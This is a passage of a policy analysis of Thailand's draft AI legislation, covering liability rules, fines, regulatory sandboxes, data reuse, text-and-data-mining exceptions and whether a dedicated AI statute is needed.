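BSA also proposes protecting companies from liability if they follow a recognised risk-management standard. As a fallback, it wants courts to treat compliance with the standard as evidence of due care. Such evidence would help companies little under Section 62 as drafted, because even careful companies would be liable. It would be useful only if ETDA returned to fault-based liability.

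Consumer and human rights groups have focused more on protection and accountability. In March 2024, Thailand Consumer Council president Boonyeun Siritham said no law protected Thai consumers from possible problems with AI, according to the Bangkok Post's *Consumer council sets sights on AI*. The council wanted the government to update the Consumer Protection Act and campaigned against misleading information, privacy violations and discrimination on AI-driven platforms. At the annual Human Rights Assembly on 27 August 2026, participants discussed promoting the draft Act as a way to assess risks and establish who is responsible, according to The Active (2026), a news site of public broadcaster Thai PBS.

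Joint liability would serve that aim because victims could claim without first working out which company caused the failure. ETDA could keep this protection and still answer BSA's objection about control by letting victims claim the full amount from any liable party, and letting that party recover the others' shares according to their responsibility.

### An example: a missed tumour

Suppose a company in Singapore sells software that marks suspicious areas on lung scans, and a public hospital in Chiang Mai uses it. In January the software marks nothing on a patient's scan, and the radiologist also sees nothing suspicious. In October another hospital finds a tumour that was already visible on the January scan.

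Unless a royal decree has designated such software as high-risk, neither the company nor the hospital would have high-risk duties, and the patient would probably have to rely on existing law.

Under a decree, the company would have to make the software fit for its purpose and appoint a representative in Thailand. The hospital would have to follow the company's instructions, assign someone capable of overseeing the software and keep its logs. The committee could also set terms in their contract and require the processing to be done in Thailand. After discovering the error, the hospital would have to limit further damage, for instance by rechecking other patients' scans, and report the problem if it revealed an unforeseen risk.

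Who pays would depend on whether anyone had broken these duties. If the company had never tested the software on the type of scanner the hospital uses and had not warned the hospital, the software could be unfit for its purpose. If the damage came to 3 million baht, the patient could claim the full amount from the company or, if joint liability works as BSA fears, from the hospital. The hospital would then have to try to recover the money from the company in Singapore.

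BSA's alternative would divide the damages according to fault. If a court found the company 80 percent responsible and the hospital 20 percent, the hospital would pay 600,000 baht and the patient would have to pursue the company for the other 2.4 million. This is fairer to the hospital, but the patient would bear the loss if the company did not pay.

It is also possible that nobody broke a duty. Good software and good radiologists still miss some tumours, so the error alone would not prove a violation. Section 62 would then probably not apply, and the patient would have to prove negligence under ordinary law.

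The six-month minimum for logs could make any claim harder to prove. By October, the hospital could lawfully have deleted the January record of what the software reported. The scan would normally remain in the patient's file, but it would not show whether the software had failed or the radiologist had dismissed a warning. Medical AI needs a longer minimum, because patients often discover this kind of harm late.

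A patient might not know that a hospital had used AI. In 2025 ETDA was considering rights to be told when AI is used, to receive an explanation of a decision and to contest it, possibly only for high-risk systems. According to Digital Policy Alert, the 2026 draft has provisions on the rights of people affected by high-risk AI, but the law firms' summaries do not mention them. ETDA's separate platform measures would include explanations and human review of automated decisions, which would help a seller suspended by an online marketplace but not a hospital patient.

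### Orders, fines and the 180-day start

The regulator could order a provider or deployer to correct inadequate measures. With the minister's approval, it could ask a court to suspend a service, stop an organisation from using a system or order a product recall. If a provider still did not comply, the regulator could ask the court to make internet companies block the system in Thailand.

The 2025 principles would have let regulators enter premises to seize products containing prohibited AI, and order companies to stop providing or using prohibited or high-risk AI. Court approval gives companies more protection against a mistaken or politically motivated shutdown, but it could delay action against a dangerous product. A hospital could still stop using faulty software without waiting for a court.

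Administrative fines would range from 1 million to 5 million baht, or roughly 30,000 to 150,000 US dollars. The EU's maximum fine for using banned AI is 35 million euros or 7 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Thai fines could hurt a small local company but would hardly affect a large foreign one. The main deterrent for large foreign companies would be a blocking order or a large damages claim, so removing Section 62, as BSA proposes, would make the law much weaker.

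Most of these duties take effect 180 days after the Act is published, but the decrees and standards may not be ready by then. BSA therefore asks for 12 to 18 months, counted from the publication of the relevant decrees and guidelines.

For high-risk systems, the main risk is that a decree will appear after the 180 days and apply immediately, rather than that companies will have to comply without one. Starting the 180-day period when the government publishes each decree would solve this. The content duties do not depend on a high-risk decree, and companies could already use an international standard to mark images and video. Delaying those duties by a year or more would mainly postpone protection against deceptive content.

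## The regulatory sandbox and the promotion of AI

The regulatory sandbox is the best-known measure in ETDA's three texts for promoting AI. It lets a company test a new system under supervision, with relaxed or adapted rules. ONDE's 2022 decree, which was mainly about control, apparently had no equivalent.

### How a sandbox works

ETDA cites driverless cars as an example of why Thailand needs a regulatory sandbox. The Transport Ministry's regulations do not accommodate autonomous vehicles, according to The Thaiger's *Thailand plans AI legislation to boost adoption and governance*. The AI law would let the relevant agencies write rules for such technology and let companies test it in controlled settings.

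Suppose a company wants to run a driverless shuttle between a Bangkok railway station and a hospital. It applies to the authority in charge of the sandbox, describing the vehicle, the route, the rules it cannot meet and the dangers to other road users. If the authority accepts the plan, it sets conditions, such as a maximum of five vehicles, a speed limit of 30 km/h, a safety operator on board, insurance and a time limit of 12 months. During the trial the company reports collisions and near misses, and the authority can stop the test. At the end the company either qualifies for ordinary permission or takes the shuttle off the road. The authority may also use the results to change the rules for everyone. Without a fixed end, the exemption would give the company a permanent advantage over competitors that follow the normal rules.

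ETDA could approve such a plan today, but its approval would not bind the traffic police, because an agency cannot waive another agency's rules. The Transport Ministry could change its own regulations, but it could not set aside an act of parliament unless that act allowed exemptions. A sandbox law can deal with this by giving one body the power to waive other agencies' rules, or by letting each agency relax the rules it enforces.

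Other governments have also turned to legislation. The Texas Business and Commerce Code's *Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Sandbox Program*, in effect since January 2026, involves both a state technology department and the "applicable agency" that would normally regulate the participant. The UK government plans a bill to allow sandboxes across the economy, including for AI products that existing rules hold back, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *New regulatory sandbox powers*.

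Some sandboxes need no new law. The Bank of Thailand has been able to run one for financial technology for years because it supervises the companies that take part. According to MLex's *Thailand digital agency weighs AI governance sandbox, 5G-Advanced upgrade* (2026), the digital ministry was considering another in August 2026, in which it and its agencies would test guidelines for government use of AI.

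### The Thai sandboxes and the European one

| Text | Who may enter | What the authority may relax | Shield for participants | Protection for people affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 bill | AI operators | Certain laws and regulations, if ETDA thinks it necessary | Not stated in published summaries | Controlled testing; no details in published summaries |
| 2025 principles | Private entities that reach an agreement with the agency in charge | Limits on reusing personal data; other rules not specified | No penalties for harm if they act in good faith | Right to claim damages; data reuse only in the public interest |
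| 2026 draft Act | Those testing AI in regulated sectors | Not stated in published summaries | Not stated in published summaries | Not stated in published summaries |
| EU AI Act | Providers whose plan the authority accepts | Fines, and some limits on reusing personal data | No fines under the Act if they follow the plan and official guidance in good faith | Right to claim damages; authority can stop the test; detailed conditions for data reuse |

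The 2023 bill had the broadest waiver. ETDA could have set aside certain laws for a test whenever it thought this necessary, according to Norton Rose Fulbright (2023). That would have solved the shuttle company's problem, but also let a digital agency decide when road safety or medical rules should not apply. Participants could also have asked the regulator for recommendations, Buranatrevedhya and Saekow write.

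In 2025 ETDA proposed leaving the trials to the agencies that supervise each field, as Leesa-nguansuk and Tortermvasana reported. The Transport Ministry, which knows the dangers, would then oversee the shuttle. But one product can fall under several agencies. If the shuttle carried patients and filmed its passengers, the company might also need agreement from the health and privacy regulators.

The 2025 principles also included a safe harbour, meaning protection from penalties. According to Tilleke & Gibbins, participants acting in good faith should not be punished for harm caused during the experiment, but would still have to pay civil damages. If the shuttle hit a cyclist, the company would not be fined, but the cyclist could still sue. This division is sensible because the cyclist never agreed to take part in the experiment.

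It is unclear how much of this remains in the 2026 draft. Tilleke & Gibbins describe a sandbox for "regulated sectors", and Digital Policy Alert confirms that the draft covers sandboxes and data reuse, but neither mentions a safe harbour. Without one, a company that breached one of its duties under the Act during a trial could face both a fine and strict liability. Limiting the sandbox to regulated sectors could also exclude some useful tests. For example, a company whose software ranks job applicants might not have a regulator to apply to.

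Timing will also affect what the sandbox can do, because any trials that begin before the Act's risk and content duties apply will need relief mainly from older sectoral laws. Early laboratory work would not need a sandbox, because the draft exempts it.

The EU AI Act requires every member state to set up at least one AI sandbox or join one with other states. The original deadline was August 2026. Before Thailand's 2026 draft appeared, Kosada Law described sandboxes as mandatory for EU states and voluntary in Thailand. Participation is voluntary for companies in both the EU and Thailand.

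In the EU sandbox, the company and the authority agree on a plan for the test. The authority supervises the test and writes an exit report, which the company can use as evidence that its system complies with the Act. Small companies get priority and normally pay nothing. The sandbox does not suspend other laws, however, so it would not by itself allow a driverless shuttle on a public road. ETDA's 2023 proposal went further in that respect.

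### Data sharing and reuse

The 2023 bill would also have set up guidelines and methods for exchanging or selling data, which Norton Rose Fulbright thought might increase competition in the AI market. A small Thai company may have to buy data that a large company can collect itself.

Under Thailand's Personal Data Protection Act, an organisation that wants to use personal data for a new purpose must generally inform the people concerned and get their consent, unless that act or another law allows the new use. A hospital that collected lung scans for treatment could therefore struggle to use them to train a tumour detector. The 2025 principles would have allowed such reuse inside a sandbox if it served the public interest. The Thaiger reports that "strict conditions" would apply, but does not list them. The 2026 draft also has provisions on data reuse, but it is unclear from the published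 summaries whether they apply only in a sandbox.

The EU's conditions would be a good starting point. A company may reuse personal data in a sandbox only for certain public-interest purposes, such as health or transport safety, and only if anonymised or synthetic data would not be enough. It must keep the data in an isolated environment, may not use the processing to make decisions about the people concerned, and must delete the data when the trial ends. These rules would protect the hospital's patients without requiring 50,000 consent forms.

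The 2026 draft would also create infrastructure for sharing data through the Big Data Institute, a national public organisation. On 31 July 2026, while comments on the AI draft were still open, the institute began a separate consultation on the principles of a data-sharing law, which ran until 31 August. Tilleke & Gibbins' *Thailand Launches Public Consultation on Draft Data-Sharing Law* (2026) reports that this law would be the country's first comprehensive framework for sharing government and private-sector data and would set up a central system.

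The two proposals could easily overlap. If parliament passes both, a hospital would need to know which one governs the scans it shares with an AI company. ETDA could avoid this by leaving general sharing rules to the data-sharing law and keeping only AI-specific rules, such as those on reuse in a sandbox.

### Text and data mining

Text and data mining means analysing large numbers of works by computer, which usually involves copying them. AI companies do this to train their models. Thailand has no copyright exception for it comparable to those in Singapore and Japan, according to Managing IP's *Copyright challenges in AI model training under Thailand’s legal framework*. Thai copyright law does allow some copying for non-profit research or study, but a company training a commercial model cannot rely on that.

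The 2025 principles proposed a copyright exception for text and data mining similar to the EU's. EU law lets research organisations mine works to which they have lawful access, and lets anyone else do so unless the copyright owner has reserved the right. Tilleke & Gibbins say the Thai proposal would limit commercial use in the same way. Global Law Experts mention only research and development, but add that the exception would give developers access to copyrighted data for training.

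BSA urged ETDA in June 2025 to include an exception. Later that month, Copyright Alliance's *Thailand Draft AI Principles* (2025) objected to the proposal, citing the existing market for licensing works to AI companies. Licences work well for a newspaper archive or a music catalogue with a known owner, but a developer could not negotiate with the owners of millions of web pages. The EU approach allows both an exception and licensing, since a newspaper can reserve its rights and sell a licence. Small rights holders benefit less, because they may not know how to reserve their rights or may not notice when a developer ignores the reservation.

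Neither the published summaries of the 2026 draft nor BSA's detailed comments on the draft mention text and data mining. BSA mentions contributing to an AI and Copyright Working Group at ETDA, so the agency may have moved the question there. According to Tilleke & Gibbins, Vietnam's amended intellectual property law already allows the use of lawfully published text and data to train AI, as long as this does not unreasonably affect the owners' rights.

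### Standards, incentives and the AI governance centre

The 2023 bill provided for AI standards, standard contract terms and methods of risk assessment. It would have required some contract terms to be public, to prevent unfair clauses, and offered the risk assessment methods as guidance. Tun-atiruj reports that the 2026 draft keeps the emphasis on standards and adds certification. The draft would also encourage industries to regulate themselves, and the government could consider a company's compliance with good practice when selecting projects for investment promotion.

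This gives companies a reason to adopt controls before a regulator orders them to, but only if someone checks that they have done so. Without checks, a company could write a code of conduct and collect a tax break without changing its practices. In 2025 Touchapon Kraisingkorn, head of AI Labs at the Thai software company Amity, proposed a certification programme for AI auditors, which would help with these checks. He also wanted lighter compliance tiers for small and medium-sized companies, The Thaiger reports. Without them, small companies would find it harder to afford the paperwork and could lose the incentives to larger rivals.

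BSA's proposed protection from liability would also cover companies certified under the Act. That would be a much larger reward than an advantage in applying for investment benefits, and injured people would bear part of the cost. A certificate can show that a company manages risk systematically, but not that a particular product was safe.

ETDA has been able to work on AI governance without an AI act. It set up its AI governance centre in 2022 as a "clinic", according to Global Law Experts. Under the 2025 principles, the centre would also have supported pilot projects and sandboxes and collected data on the country's readiness for AI. At the end of June 2026 ETDA planned to turn it into the AI Governance Practice Center, which would help organisations from the first readiness check to monitoring after deployment, according to Pattaya Mail's *Thailand expands AI governance efforts with week-long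 national forum*. Tanaset writes that ETDA also released 12 toolkits for assessing ethical impact that week and ran the country's first AI red-teaming exercise, a simulated attack on the banking sector to find weaknesses.

### Does Thailand need a statute now?

One of ETDA's two main reasons for a law is that non-binding rules are not enough. Its senior adviser Sak Segkhoonthod said in June 2025 that Thailand had so far relied on guidelines and needed a law to deal with the effects of AI, Leesa-nguansuk reported. Guidelines cannot force a careless company to fix a product or compensate anyone, and a company that ignores them is unlikely to visit ETDA's centre for advice.

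Besides guidelines, Thailand can use existing laws as an alternative to an AI act. The privacy regulator already enforces binding rules on personal data and planned to publish practical guidance on AI by the end of 2026 (Galvez, 2026, *Thailand urges businesses to use privacy law to strengthen AI governance*). The consumer protection board has gone further and now requires advertisers, under the Consumer Protection Act, to label images made or edited with AI if these could mislead buyers about a product, Tilleke & Gibbins reported in March 2026. Some of the 2026 draft's labelling duties would therefore repeat rules that already apply.

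Pachara Naripthaphan of the Securities and Exchange Commission argues for using existing law first, and these examples support him. He also wants the government to study the likely impact of new rules before drafting them, and to review them periodically with companies, academics and civil society. Post Today reports that he considers Singapore, with its practical and flexible guidelines, a closer model for Thailand than the EU. His approach works less well for discrimination in hiring, one of the problems he would leave to existing law, because Thai privacy law barely covers how software ranks applicants.

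ETDA's other reason for an AI law is that it would remove barriers. The "existing law first" argument is weak here because existing law is sometimes the barrier. If an act of parliament requires a human driver, only parliament can change it or authorise someone to grant exemptions. Reusing personal data without consent and copying works to train commercial models also need a legal basis.

Yet this reason supports a much smaller law than ETDA's draft. In 2025 Tilleke & Gibbins noted that Thailand could introduce most of the proposed support measures without new legislation. Training, toolkits and voluntary standards don't require a new law, and the Transport Ministry can revise its own regulations. The Board of Investment can already attach conditions to its incentives, and Pachara wants it to require investors in AI and data centres to train workers, add value in Thailand and work with the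 country's electronics industry. A short act on sandbox exemptions and data reuse would remove the main remaining barriers, and parliament could debate high-risk duties and strict liability separately.

A short act would leave people harmed by AI with only the protection they have now, and a second bill might never follow. Neighbouring Vietnam has already enacted a risk-based AI law, the first dedicated AI legislation in Southeast Asia, according to Rajah & Tann Asia. But the need for speed is a weak argument for the 2026 draft, because many of its duties would depend on decrees the government has yet to write.

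Separate laws would also divide promotion from enforcement, as the 2022 and 2023 drafts did. In published comments on the 2026 draft, critics object to particular controls rather than to combining promotion and enforcement in one law. BSA, for instance, argues that strict liability would deter the same Thai companies and public bodies that the promotional measures should help.

Combining promotion and regulation lets a regulator that supervises trials learn how a technology fails before it writes permanent rules. But an agency that recruits companies into a programme may hesitate to punish them. Leaving trials to sector regulators and enforcement to ETDA would reduce that risk, provided the sector regulators are able to run the trials. According to The Thaiger, when ETDA collected views from 80 organisations in 2025, including Google and Microsoft, respondents supported its balance between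 banning harmful uses and promoting innovation, but some questioned whether sector regulators were ready to supervise AI.
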